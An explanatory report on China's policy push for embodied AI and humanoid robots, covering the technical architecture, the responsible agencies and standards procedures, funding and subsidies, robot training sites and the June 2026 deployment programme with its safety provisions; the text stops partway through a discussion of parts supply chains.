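# China's national push for embodied AI and humanoid robots, and what it means for safety oversight

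## What embodied AI is and who governs it in China

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. The Chinese term is 具身智能, "embodied intelligence". A humanoid robot is one such machine, with a roughly human form, usually two arms and two legs, and is meant to work in places built for people. China's government has made both embodied AI and humanoid robots a national priority. Chinese factories already make these machines by the thousand, but government ministries are still writing the safety rules for them.

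*China's Diverging AI Path* (Stokols) describes embodied systems as ones that interact with their surroundings through sensors (cameras, microphones, touch sensors) and actuators (motors, limbs, wheels). Because these systems produce movement, their mistakes can directly harm people or objects nearby. A chatbot, usually running in a distant data centre, takes in and produces text or pictures, so its mistakes cause bodily harm only if a person or another machine acts on them.

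Ordinary factory robots also move, but they need very little intelligence to do so. In *Embodied AI*, a report for the German think tank MERICS, Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) describe most of China's industrial robots as fixed, single-purpose machines for jobs such as assembly and sorting. Engineers arrange the workplace around the robot so that each part arrives at the position set in the robot's program. The hope is that robots with embodied AI will adapt to their surroundings instead.

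Humanoids are still a tiny share of robot production. Chang and colleagues put China's 2025 output at about 12,800, roughly 90 percent of the world total, compared with more than half a million industrial robots. *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026), an article in the state economic newspaper 经济参考报, gives shipments of about 17,000 from more than 140 makers. The two counts may differ partly because there is no settled definition of a humanoid. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that an August 2026 draft from the industry ministry defines a humanoid as a machine run by AI that resembles a person in shape and ability and can do complicated jobs on its own. A strict reading of that definition would exclude many of the machines now on sale.

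### Handing over a cup, layer by layer

Suppose a humanoid has to hand a cup of water to a person sitting in a chair. The work divides into four layers.

Sensing comes first. Cameras find the cup and the person, and a depth sensor such as lidar uses laser light to measure the distance to each. An inertial unit tracks the robot's tilt. Force sensors in the hands and feet measure the grip on the cup and the weight on each foot, and encoders measure the angle of each joint. Engineers call the robot's sense of its own body "proprioception".

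Planning turns that information into intended movements. In recent robots the planner is often a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in images and an instruction and puts out robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a model as a policy

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t].$$

Here $I_t$ is the set of camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ is the instruction ("give her the water") and $q_t$ is the state of the robot's joints. The output $A_t$ is a "chunk", a short sequence of future actions. Developers usually start with a network trained on web images and text, so it can tell a cup from a vase before it sees any robot data, and then train it further on robot movements. *GIVE* (2026), a system for this kind of grasp and handover, takes an instruction and images from a head camera and a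 wrist camera, and outputs six numbers for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper.

Two limits of these planners matter for the person in the chair. Kadam and Parsa note that most planners use only current input, with no memory of earlier images. They are also slow. A large model may compute a few times a second, while the robot needs commands tens of times a second. Sending commands in chunks helps fill the gap, and some designs pair a slow vision-language model with a fast action module. But if the person moves her hand just after the planner issues a chunk, the arm may keep reaching for the old place until the next update.

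The third layer, whole-body control, keeps the robot upright while it carries out the plan. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a humanoid from LimX Dynamics, a Chinese maker. The planner sends the controller a reference motion, and the controller alters it to suit the robot's balance and its contact with the ground. If the plan is to lean forward and stretch out an arm, but the controller pulls the trunk back to avoid a fall, the hand does not reach the planned position. Yang and colleagues call this difference the "action–execution gap". They trained a planner to predict both each action and the body's actual position after it. On a candy-picking task, this planner succeeded 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 43.3 percent for a rival model.

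Chinese engineers often call the planner the "brain" and the motion controller the "cerebellum". *Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum* (2026) follows this split. The brain breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls on the cerebellum for each one, and receives feedback until the job is done.

The joint motors come last. A typical rotary joint has a motor, a reducer (gearing that trades speed for force), an encoder and a force sensor. The joint's controller repeatedly compares the measured angle with the commanded one and corrects the difference. A dynamically balancing robot needs these constant powered corrections to stay upright and may fall when its power is cut, so an emergency stop is a harder problem for it than for an arm on a fixed base.

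In October 2025, a Huawei team published *HANDO* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a design for a single system to do almost the same task, with a four-legged robot and a mounted arm instead of a humanoid. The robot found its way through a café to a seated person without a map, but the handover was still a proposal. Other teams have since gone further, but it is telling that navigation across the room came before the last half-metre, where the robot hands something to a person.

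### When a person or a script does the planning

A video of a successful handover does not show whether the robot planned the motion itself. In teleoperation, a human controls the robot from a distance. *HAF-VLA* (2026) points to systems in which an operator with a virtual-reality headset steers a humanoid's whole body. The operator replaces the planner, while the lower layers still work automatically. A script can also replace the planner if the cup, the chair and the person are all where the programmer expected them. Chang and colleagues judge that the dancing and kickboxing humanoids in corporate videos seldom act autonomously in real time, and that most follow a program or a remote operator.

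This matters for safety as well as for honest advertising. A thousand successful handovers under teleoperation are good evidence about the motors and the balance controller, but almost no evidence about the planner that will later replace the operator. Tests of the planner itself can also mislead. Kadam and Parsa review cases in which vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores failed after small changes to the scene.

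Developers also use teleoperation to train many robots. One well-known model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of teleoperated robot data. Developers now supplement such data with video of people at work, simulation and the robots' own attempts at tasks.

### How a priority travels

Chinese industrial priorities tend to first appear in central documents and then receive funding at the city level. The two most important documents are the five-year plan, which sets the direction for the whole economy, and the government work report, the premier's annual address to the national legislature. Embodied AI entered the work report in 2025 and then, as Chang and colleagues recount, the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. Neither document requires factories to buy robots, but lower-level officials can see from them which projects are likely to win approval and funds.

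Ministries then write programmes with numerical targets. In June 2026 the industry ministry and the state assets regulator sent a joint notice to ten provincial-level governments and to companies owned by the central government. The notice, reproduced in 工信微报's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), requires each province to pick at least 20 real workplaces where robots can train, and each company to pick at least 10.

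Provinces and cities add their own plans and subsidies. Some pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects, according to Chang and colleagues, or offer discounts to buyers of humanoids. Local governments sometimes act before the central government does. Shanghai published its plan for embodied AI in August 2025, months before the five-year plan appeared. Local governments compete for the same firms, and a hint in the work report is enough to prompt them to act.

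### Who does what in Beijing

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has the widest role. It promotes the robot industry and runs deployment campaigns, such as the one in June 2026. It also drafts many of the industry's standards and set up a standardization committee for humanoid robots that includes company representatives. It can approve voluntary standards for its own sectors without another agency's consent. One of these, a common method for benchmarking embodied AI, took effect on 1 June 2026 (郭, 2026, *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*).

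The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, is less directly involved in the industry. It prepares the five-year plan and steers investment. Chang and colleagues cite an NDRC representative's public warning that an overcrowded humanoid market could produce overcapacity and squeeze research funding.

The state assets regulator (the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission) acts as the owner of the central state companies. It can press energy groups and carmakers to open their sites to robots, which can help robot makers find customers. It does not write technical rules for robots.

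The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approves national standards and oversees product quality and recalls. In October 2026 it announced the first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect in 2027, according to *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's website, 央视网.

The Ministry of Science and Technology deals with robots at the research stage. On 30 November 2026 it issued ethics guidelines for developing intelligent robots. According to the summary in Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry a visible sign that they are robots, and people must be able to take over or stop them.

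The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates data, personal information and the generative AI services that companies offer to the public. It does not regulate motors or batteries, but its remit may still cover home robots because they film the rooms they work in and many also hold conversations. Some of the software may also run outside the robot. Kadam and Parsa describe a Google system, Gemini Robotics, that keeps its large model in the cloud and runs only the last stage of motion planning on the robot.

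Several of these agencies can oversee the same product. If a faulty software update caused a care robot to knock someone over, SAMR could order a recall, MIIT would probably have drafted the relevant standard, and the Cyberspace Administration would have some authority over the robot's camera recordings.

### Standards that bind and standards that do not

Much of China's product safety regulation takes the form of technical standards, whose legal force varies widely. The Standardization Law governs them. NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists the 2017 revision, in force since January 2018, as the current text. The law recognises national, sector, local, association and company standards, but only mandatory national standards (coded GB) bind everybody. Firms may ignore recommended national standards (GB/T) unless a law, contract or tender requires them.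 SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, an overview by a European project that follows Chinese standards, counted 2,111 mandatory standards at the end of 2019, against 36,877 recommended ones.

The *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017, SESEC's English translation) prohibits making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory standard. Violations carry penalties under the product-quality and consumer laws, and criminal liability in serious cases. For exports, the technical requirements depend on the contract, so foreign buyers can't assume a product meets a Chinese GB standard unless the contract specifies it.

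Recommended standards are also somewhat more binding than the name suggests. Firms must disclose which standards they follow, and they face civil liability if a product falls short of a standard they have disclosed. The *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022, SESEC translation) encourage government buyers to use recommended standards in procurement. Because this industry has so many state customers, firms could have to meet a GB/T standard to do business well before any law requires it.

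The path to a mandatory standard is longer. 国家市场监督管理总局's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), SAMR's rules on the subject, set out these stages:

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The responsible ministry, after consulting other ministries and surveying firms and consumers | None |
| Project approval | SAMR, after public comment | At least 30 days for comment, or 7 in urgent cases |
| Drafting | The ministry, or a technical committee on its behalf | Final draft normally due two years after SAMR issues the project plan, with at most one year's extension |
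| Comment on the draft | The ministry | At least 60 days, or 30 in urgent cases |
| Technical review | A technical committee, or a panel of at least 15 experts; drafters may not take part | None |
| Approval and publication | SAMR, under authority from the State Council, China's cabinet | Normally two months to approve, then 20 days to post the text free of charge |
| Transition and entry into force | Firms adapt their products | Length varies with each standard |

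The same rules set two conditions that are particularly relevant to robots. Each mandatory standard must have a named agency to enforce it and a legal basis for punishing violations, and every technical requirement must be verifiable. Laboratories routinely verify electrical safety, but it is much less obvious how to verify a ban on inducing emotional dependence in users. 周 and 张 (2026) report for Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that such a ban is planned for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids.

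That ethics standard is one of nine mandatory humanoid standards that MIIT proposed on 2 December 2026. 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the ministry's notice, invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether the projects should go ahead, and SAMR has yet to approve them. If SAMR issued the project plans in January 2027, the ordinary limits would give MIIT until January 2029 to deliver final drafts, or until January 2030 with an extension, though MIIT could deliver them sooner. The approval and transition periods would follow.

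## How the priority was set and what it pays for

China's government had promoted robots for ten years before embodied AI entered the premier's work report in 2025. *Embodied Intelligence* (Cheung, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank the Jamestown Foundation, traces the robot plans from 2015. Chang and colleagues continue the account into early 2026. *具身智能产业加速商业化落地* (寇, 2026), an article for the financial daily 证券日报, lists the central documents that followed.

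| Date | Document | Content on robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy | Robots and high-end machine tools together form one of ten priority sectors |
| 2016 | NDRC plan for the robot industry, 2016–2020 | Greater self-sufficiency in core parts such as servo motors and control systems |
| December 2021 | Robot plan under the 14th Five-Year Plan | A leading world position by 2025, with growth above 20 percent a year |
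| January 2023 | "Robotics+" action plan | Wider use in manufacturing, health care, logistics and education |
| October 2023 | MIIT's guiding opinions on humanoid robots | Breakthroughs in motion planning, AI, sensing and dexterous control |
| 2025 | Government work report | Embodied AI as a target for faster development |
| August 2025 | The State Council's AI+ initiative | Robots as "intelligent terminals" that carry AI into the economy |
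| 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | Embodied AI as a "new industry track" |
| May 2026 | Opinions on AI agents, from the Cyberspace Administration, NDRC and MIIT | Robots for guiding, cleaning, warehousing and delivery; trials of low-cost housework and care |
| June 2026 | Notice from MIIT and the state assets regulator | A deployment programme with quotas and deadlines |
| October 2026 | Opinions on technology in commerce, from the Ministry of Commerce and eight other bodies | Robots in household services and commercial logistics |

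The early plans dealt mostly with factory arms and their parts. MIIT's 2023 opinions shifted the focus to humanoids and treated the robot's "brain", "cerebellum", limbs and power supply as separate technical problems. In *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026), MIIT's science department sums up those opinions as a call for faster breakthroughs, trials in real settings and large-scale use. Embodied AI is now one of six top-priority future industries for the 15th Five-Year Plan period, according to the policy briefing *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*.

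Chinese planners have worried about relying on foreign robot parts for the whole decade. In 2016 they wanted Chinese servo motors. Beijing's city plan of 11 November 2026, reproduced in 中国基金报's *利好来了，北京市重磅发布* (2026), commits the city to supporting touch sensors, miniature reducers and small motors, because foreign suppliers might cut China off. Cheung searched 30 national and local robot policies from 2015 to May 2025 for keywords and found 180 mentions of the industrial supply chain, compared with 256 of humanoid robots. Word counts are a crude measure, since a few long humanoid plans could supply most of the mentions, but the supply-chain count is consistent with the concern in the plans themselves.

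### Venture money with a twenty-year horizon

The largest sum linked to the priority is 1 trillion yuan, or about 120 billion euros. Chang and colleagues report that a new National Venture Capital Guidance Fund and three regional funds will invest it over 20 years. A guidance fund typically puts state money into other investment funds, in the hope of attracting private money too. The 20-year period matters to robot start-ups because ordinary venture funds usually want their money back in about ten years, and a firm whose robot can't yet do a full day's work may need longer. Investors who can wait allow such a firm to spend on research before it focuses on sales.

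But the trillion yuan also has to cover other emerging technologies. Spread evenly, it comes to 50 billion yuan a year for all of them. Embodied-AI companies alone raised 123.7 billion yuan in 648 deals between January and 12 November 2026, according to data from the firm IT桔子 cited by 寇. In all of 2025 they raised 40 billion yuan in 387 deals, so the average deal nearly doubled, to about 190 million yuan. These totals combine state and private investment, so it's hard to tell how much of the surge came from the government. The plans may well have helped attract the private money too. 盘和林, an economist on an MIIT expert committee, told 寇 that the new policies draw in capital by making the industry's prospects more certain.

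Totals for "embodied AI" also depend heavily on the definition. 寇 cites an estimate by the research firm 中商产业研究院 that puts the Chinese market at 915 billion yuan in 2025, while Cheung cites an estimate of 2.8 billion yuan for humanoids in 2024. A year's growth can't explain a gap that large, so the first figure must include many machines that aren't humanoid.

A second central fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, launched in 2025 with $8.2 billion. It also covers more than robots, though Cheung lists combining AI with physical machines as one of its purposes.

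### How a subsidy changes a purchase

Local funding is smaller but affects firms' decisions more directly. The subsidies of up to 30 percent of project costs and the discounts for humanoid buyers make it cheaper to try a robot, but probably not by enough to make the robot profitable.

A factory might pay 300,000 yuan for one humanoid, the bottom of the average price range in Chang and colleagues. They cite a calculation by Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan if it replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and the factory wants to recover its money in two years. A subsidy of 30 percent on the full price would bring the cost down to 210,000 yuan, which is still above the broker's threshold and equal to a little over two and a half years of wages. Recovering the money in that time would require the robot to do a whole worker's job, but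 the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, puts humanoids in Chinese factories at half of human efficiency. At that rate, the payback period would exceed five years unless the robot worked longer shifts.

A factory that takes the subsidy mostly gains experience or a good relationship with the local government. The robot maker gains more, because each subsidised trial gives it a customer, a workplace and data that it could not otherwise afford.

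Other subsidies go directly to the makers. Cheung's examples include up to 30 million yuan for robot innovation centres in Jiangsu, up to 100 million for approved special projects in Guangdong and up to 200 million for research institutions in Suzhou. Zhejiang pays consumers 15 percent of the price of a smart home robot, up to 2,000 yuan. The subsidy reaches this cap at a price of about 13,300 yuan, so it helps to sell cheap household machines but would barely reduce the price of a humanoid.

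In February 2026 Minhang, a district of Shanghai, issued *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026), a set of measures to carry out the city's plan. The district covers up to 30 percent of research spending on core parts, with a ceiling of 30 million yuan, but only after the firm owns the intellectual property and has the product on the market. These conditions give firms a reason to develop their own joints or sensors instead of buying them, and to get them on sale quickly. The district also covers up to 30 percent of computing costs, with a ceiling of 5 million yuan a year. It subsidizes purchases of embodied-AI products too, but only if the buyer and seller are not affiliated, so that a company can't collect the subsidy by selling robots within its own group.

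Cheung calls the result a "subsidy race" between provinces. He also argues that local governments limit this competition by specialising, with Shanghai focusing on medical robots and Beijing on robots for elder care. Specialisation seems the weaker tendency, since nearly every large plan covers factories, services and emergency work.

### Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing

Shanghai's plan of August 2025 aims for breakthroughs in algorithms and, according to a headline on 财经网, a core industry worth more than 50 billion yuan by 2027. Shenzhen has also issued guidance on robots and has relied on its large technology companies. In 2024 Huawei opened an embodied-AI innovation centre there with the city government and 16 companies. MIIT and the governments of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up centres where firms can test robots for industrial use.

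The Beijing plan, which runs to 2028, is newer and much more specific. 中国基金报 gives these targets, among others:

- at least five humanoid makers of international rank and ten that lead within China;
- factories in the city that can produce 200,000 complete robots a year;
- more than a million hours of robot data from at least 100 real settings;
- robots that run for over 2,000 hours between failures and last more than five years.

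Two thousand hours is about 250 eight-hour shifts, so a robot that met the target would fail roughly once in a working year. Beijing alone wants capacity for more than fifteen times China's 2025 humanoid output, though its figure also covers embodied robots of other shapes. The plan gives the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region a quarter of national capacity. If both figures held, China would be able to make at least 800,000 such machines a year. The city intends to build capacity ahead of demand "to an appropriate degree", which is the kind of decision the NDRC's overcapacity warning was about.

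Neighbouring Tianjin has a plan for the same years, *天津市智能机器人产业创新发展行动方案（2026—2028年）*. Both cities aim to get more than 60 percent of parts from within the region, which suggests they coordinated on at least that target.

### The robot schools

Chinese governments and companies are paying to build a collection of robot movement data because none existed that was comparable to the internet text chatbots learned from. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that China had more than 70 sites for training robots and recording the results at the end of June 2026, with over 40 more under construction or planned. The count comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT.

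Training the robots is slow. Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026) describes a site in Xiong'an, a new city under construction south-west of Beijing, where a subsidiary of China Xiong'an Group teaches robots to take out the rubbish. Instructors wear virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons to steer the robot through the task in a full-scale copy of a workplace. One instructor said that just picking something up took more than 1,000 repetitions. The full sequence (pick up the rubbish, stand up, drop it in the bin) took another week. Staff then label the recordings, divide each movement into smaller steps and mark the objects in every frame.

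The recordings train AI models and also go into a city data exchange, where other firms will later be able to share or buy them. This means a start-up has to own less itself. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robotics company in Hangzhou, told reporters that training data alone used to cost a firm tens of millions of yuan for a single application, and that a national pilot base in the city now offers data, computing power and test settings in one place. Zhang is a satisfied tenant of the base, and neither article gives a measured saving. But a saving is plausible, since firms that need a robot to do the same task, such as opening a microwave, can share recordings instead of each building a place to make them.

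A site can also find customers for robot makers. The provincial site in Guangdong regularly brings makers together with manufacturers, hospitals and energy companies. It is less certain whether the sites can support themselves. Wang Maolin, who co-founded an embodied-AI platform in Shenzhen, wants them to sell training as a service, because selling data alone may not repay the large investment. At one robot school in Hangzhou, only four of the 30 robots in the first class had been put to work after more than two months, and only one of those was in a production workshop. The other three guide museum visitors, show people round the school and play the piano.

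Buyers of shared data need a way to judge its quality. An industry standard on the quality of embodied-AI datasets, drafted by more than 40 organisations, was due to take effect on 1 November 2026, according to Xinhua. MIIT then issued five humanoid standards on 16 November, some of them on robot training (中金在线, *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准*, 2026). A day later, 钛媒体's *工信部批准《人工智能 关键基础技术 具身智能数据生成系统技术要求》等274项行业标准* reported another standard, on the technical requirements for systems that generate embodied-AI data. All are voluntary, but a data exchange or its buyers could make them a condition of sale.

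### The June 2026 programme

On 9 June 2026, MIIT and the state assets regulator published the notice that set a work schedule for the priority. It went to Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan, and to companies owned by the central government. Other provinces and firms may also take part. The full text, in 工信微报, contains no penalty for failure, but a state company can't easily ignore a request from its owner.

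The settings fall into three groups. Industrial settings include production, inspection, maintenance and warehousing. Service settings include restaurants, shops, medical care and rehabilitation. "Special" settings include workplace safety, emergency rescue and disaster prevention. Each province must have at least 20 sites covering at least two of the groups, and each central company must have at least ten in its own line of business. A site can be as small as one workstation. The ministries ask for places where needs are clear, work is standardised and the project could make economic sense, with as few alterations as possible.

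The programme then runs through these steps:

1. By 30 June, provinces and companies name their sites and send in a work plan.
2. The owner of each site (the "user") forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider, along with parts suppliers, model developers and research institutes. They are encouraged to sign an agreement on performance targets, the limits of the task, intellectual property and the division of profits.
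3. The consortium trains the robot on the job. It records movements, forces and sequences of actions, including what happens when something goes wrong.
4. The user, or an outside body that the user appoints, writes a test and sets the pass mark. The test covers the robot's success rate, gains in efficiency, safety and reliability, and economic viability.
5. If the robot passes, the province or company promotes its regular use at that site and at similar ones.
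6. By 30 November, everyone reports the results to the two ministries.

That left less than six months from start to finish. Shao Hao, head of the robotics lab at the phone maker Vivo, said the short deadline could help firms settle on workable designs sooner (Tian, 2026, *From dance to factory floor*). Tianjin seems to have allowed more time. Its plan calls for at least 20 such training spaces by the end of 2028, although choosing a site is quicker than building it up.

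Before June, a manager at a state energy company could turn down a robot maker without consequence. Now the company has ten places to fill, and any left empty will show up in the November report. The notice also makes it cheaper to accept robots by encouraging "humanoid robots as a service", in which users lease the machine or pay according to its results, so they can return a robot that disappoints. Provinces and central companies are to support the work with special funds and awards. The two ministries commit no new central fund in the notice, but they offer regions and firms with good results favourable treatment in policies, standards and projects, which may be worth more to a robot maker than a grant.

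The briefing *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* describes the quotas and the duty to copy successful solutions as a mechanism for scaling up rather than another demonstration programme. That seems to be an accurate description of the design, but it leaves open whether the robots can pass an honest test.

### What "10,000-unit scale" refers to

The programme has two numerical goals for the end of 2026. The first is more than a hundred "high-value" applications, which is not demanding because the ten provinces would produce 200 sites if each met its minimum, not counting any from the central companies.

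The second goal, the one that made headlines, is for the programme to help create the *capacity* to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 units (带动形成万台级规模落地能力). The country could have that capacity with far fewer robots at work. The press overstated the goal. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describes it as more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, and Tian likewise writes of 10,000 units deployed by the end of the year.

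Foreigners and journalists aren't the only people who make the mistake of adopting the looser reading. Wei Kai, head of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told 经济参考报 that "ten-thousand-unit" deployment tasks would quickly raise orders for robots and for Chinese motors, reducers and sensors. A robot maker deciding how many machines to build would want to know which reading its customers believe.

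The 10,000 units are not necessarily humanoids either. Provinces and companies report their plans on an official form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表* (2026), which combines humanoids, four-legged robots and other complete machines in one total. Humanoids on the form can have wheels instead of legs. The form's worked example is a plan for ten robots at one factory. At ten per site, the provincial minimum would yield 2,000 machines, and the other 8,000 would have to come from central companies, larger sites or repeating the deployments elsewhere.

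### Safety conditions on the money and the targets

The June notice says robot makers should improve collision detection, force limits, emergency braking and "black box" recorders so that people can safely work among the machines. It also says local officials should consult an industry's own safety regulator where there is one. Under the notice, provinces and companies should set up early warnings for the risks of large-scale deployment, and may explore insurance for humanoids.

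Only one of these provisions is a condition. A robot must pass the user's test, which includes safety, before the authorities promote its regular use. But the notice sets no minimum score, and the user who chooses the pass mark also has to help fill a quota. An outside tester is optional. Regions and firms with "good results" receive the favourable treatment, and the notice does not separately require a clean safety record. Near its end, the task list mentions rules on which products are safe enough to admit, who is responsible for a failure and how to respond to an emergency. It places them among the lessons that participants should draw from the programme.

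The reporting form, which shows more concretely what officials will look at, requires technical indicators "such as precision, efficiency and reliability". In the worked example, a humanoid plugs test connectors into battery packs that carry several hundred volts. This job exposes human workers to electric arcs, so giving it to a robot improves their safety. The robot must place the connector to within half a millimetre, finish each cycle within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99 percent of the time. A robot that only just met these requirements would make 240 attempts an hour and fail two or three times. The example sets no limit on the damage from a failed attempt and no rule for what the robot should do if a person walks up to it.

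Beijing's plan has a separate chapter on safety. The city wants research on overload protection, emergency braking, defences against malicious attacks and ways to audit a robot's decisions, as well as a centre for testing and certification. The chapter has no numerical targets, though almost every other chapter does. The plan lists key technologies, new products, pilot production and typical applications as areas for more funding. The list is open-ended, so safety research could still qualify, perhaps as a key technology.

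Both the notice and the Beijing plan also call for a robot identity system so that officials can trace a machine from factory to scrapyard. *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026), a city government announcement from the day after the notice, describes a platform that gives each humanoid a unique identity, although the "ID cards" themselves were still to come.

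## The government's case for the push

Chinese officials and robot makers want embodied AI because the country is running short of workers and because they think AI should do physical work as well as produce text and pictures. They expect to succeed because China already has the factories and parts suppliers that a robot industry needs.

### Too few workers

Chang and colleagues list a growing labour shortage and rising wages among the main drivers of China's robot expansion. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, expects shortages to keep pushing up demand. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation forecasts growth of 5 to 10 percent a year in China through 2029.

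A 2024 report co-written by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the research institute under MIIT, makes the argument more fully. *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, summarises it. Robots would take jobs that people avoid, such as work in extreme heat or cold. They would also look after old people, a duty that Chinese custom gives to working-age relatives. A care robot could therefore ease the shortage without replacing any employee, if it let a daughter who now stays at home take a job.

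All this is a good argument for automation, but not necessarily for humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) points out that an ordinary industrial robot has fewer joints and simpler controls than a humanoid, so it is faster and more reliable at repetitive work. The federation expects such machines to remain the backbone of precision manufacturing, and thinks humanoids are better suited to service tasks. The labor shortage is also uneven. Youth unemployment is around 17 percent, so China seems to lack workers for particular jobs more than workers in general.

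### AI for the "real economy"

President Xi Jinping has said for years that digital technology should serve the "real economy" (实体经济), meaning the production of goods and essential services rather than finance and online platforms. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer trace this view partly to the 2008 financial crisis, which party historians read as a warning against relying on the "virtual" economy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025, the party probably concluded that Chinese AI was good enough to use in factories. A property crisis and weak consumer spending gave it another reason to look for growth there.

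Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science department, made the same case at a press conference in October 2026. He called embodied AI a key way to connect digital AI with the physical world, and humanoids an "entry point" to the wider industry (Zhang 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). This may explain why the ministry promotes humanoids so heavily even though factory arms do far more work. Humanoids have to walk, see and grasp, so they need better motors, sensors and models, which makers of other robots can then use.

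The ministry's research institute hopes robots will eventually replace humans as the most flexible units on a production line. Today, people do whatever the fixed machines can't, and a manager can move them to a new task with a few words. A robot that learned from speech and gestures could be just as easy to reassign.

Some supporters have larger aims that don't depend on humanoids soon paying for themselves in factories. Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, argues that language models have given machines a command of language, but that they must also act in the physical world and learn from it to become generally intelligent. The military newspaper PLA Daily calls for robots that can make their own tactical decisions, partly because electronic jamming would affect them less.

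### The industrial base argument

The industrial base argument is that China's factories, parts suppliers and electric-vehicle industry give it a lasting advantage in robots. Its supporters reason that a large robot and car industry sustains many parts makers, which lowers the price of humanoids. Lower prices lead to more deployment, and deployed robots produce data for training better ones.

China's push starts from a strong base in industrial robots. Chinese factories had 2,027,000 of them at the end of 2024, twice as many as three years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). They installed another 354,000 in 2025, or 59 percent of installations worldwide, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China therefore has many engineers and customers who are used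 to automation, but most of these robots are fixed machines and don't show that it can build a good humanoid. Chinese makers supplied 30 percent of the domestic market in 2020 and 57 percent in 2024. Their share slipped to 55 percent in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster.

Electric cars contribute parts. Chang and colleagues give the examples of the carmaker GAC, whose GoMate robot runs on batteries derived from its cars, and XPeng, whose Iron robot navigates with sensors and algorithms from self-driving. Lidar, cameras and motors also carry over. The saving depends on how much of a robot's cost these parts make up, and McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives a breakdown:

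| Part of the robot | Share of parts cost | Help from the car industry |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators (the units that move the joints) | 40–60% | Strong for motors, magnets and bearings; weak for precision gears and screws |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Strong for cameras and lidar; weak for force and touch |
| Computers and controls | 10–15% | Strong, but nobody sells a standard, safety-certified unit for humanoids |
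| Structure | 5–10% | Not specified |
| Batteries | 5–10% | Strong |

The battery, the car part China is best known for, makes up a small share of a humanoid's cost. Actuators make up the largest share. The car industry helps with their motors, but much less with the gears and screws that turn a motor's spin into precise movement. Camera systems from self-driving cars are also often too bulky or use too much power to go in a humanoid without a redesign.

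The best-known number in the argument, that 63 percent of the key companies in the humanoid parts chain are Chinese, is also the least reliable. Chang and colleagues take it from a February 2025 study by the bank Morgan Stanley. China Innovation Watch's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* repeats the figure, but also puts China's share of the "body", or hardware, at only 45 percent and names American firms as the leaders in the "brain". A newspaper account reposted in Climateer Investing's *China holds dominant position in humanoid robot ecosystem* (2025) gives China 45 percent of integrators, the firms that adapt whole robots to a customer's needs. It is hard to see how these shares could add up to 63 percent overall.

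Other counts differ. *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley's 'Humanoid 100' list* (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, 2025) reports 37 Chinese companies on the bank's list of 100, while Sun (2026) cites a separate count, mostly of hardware firms, in which 56 of 100 are Chinese. All of these counts give a small screw maker the same weight as Nvidia, the American chip company, and none measures how much of the world's supply comes from China.

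Production capacity is a better measure. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share at 90 percent for the permanent magnets in motors, 40 percent for precision bearings, 40 percent for joint encoders and 30 percent for driver boards and power electronics. China leads every other country listed in each case, but it is close to a monopoly only in magnets.

The next step in the argument, from parts to prices, has good support. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. Finished humanoids are harder to compare. Chang and colleagues put the G1, from the Hangzhou firm Unitree, at about €11,650 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at more than €120,000, but the G1 is much smaller.

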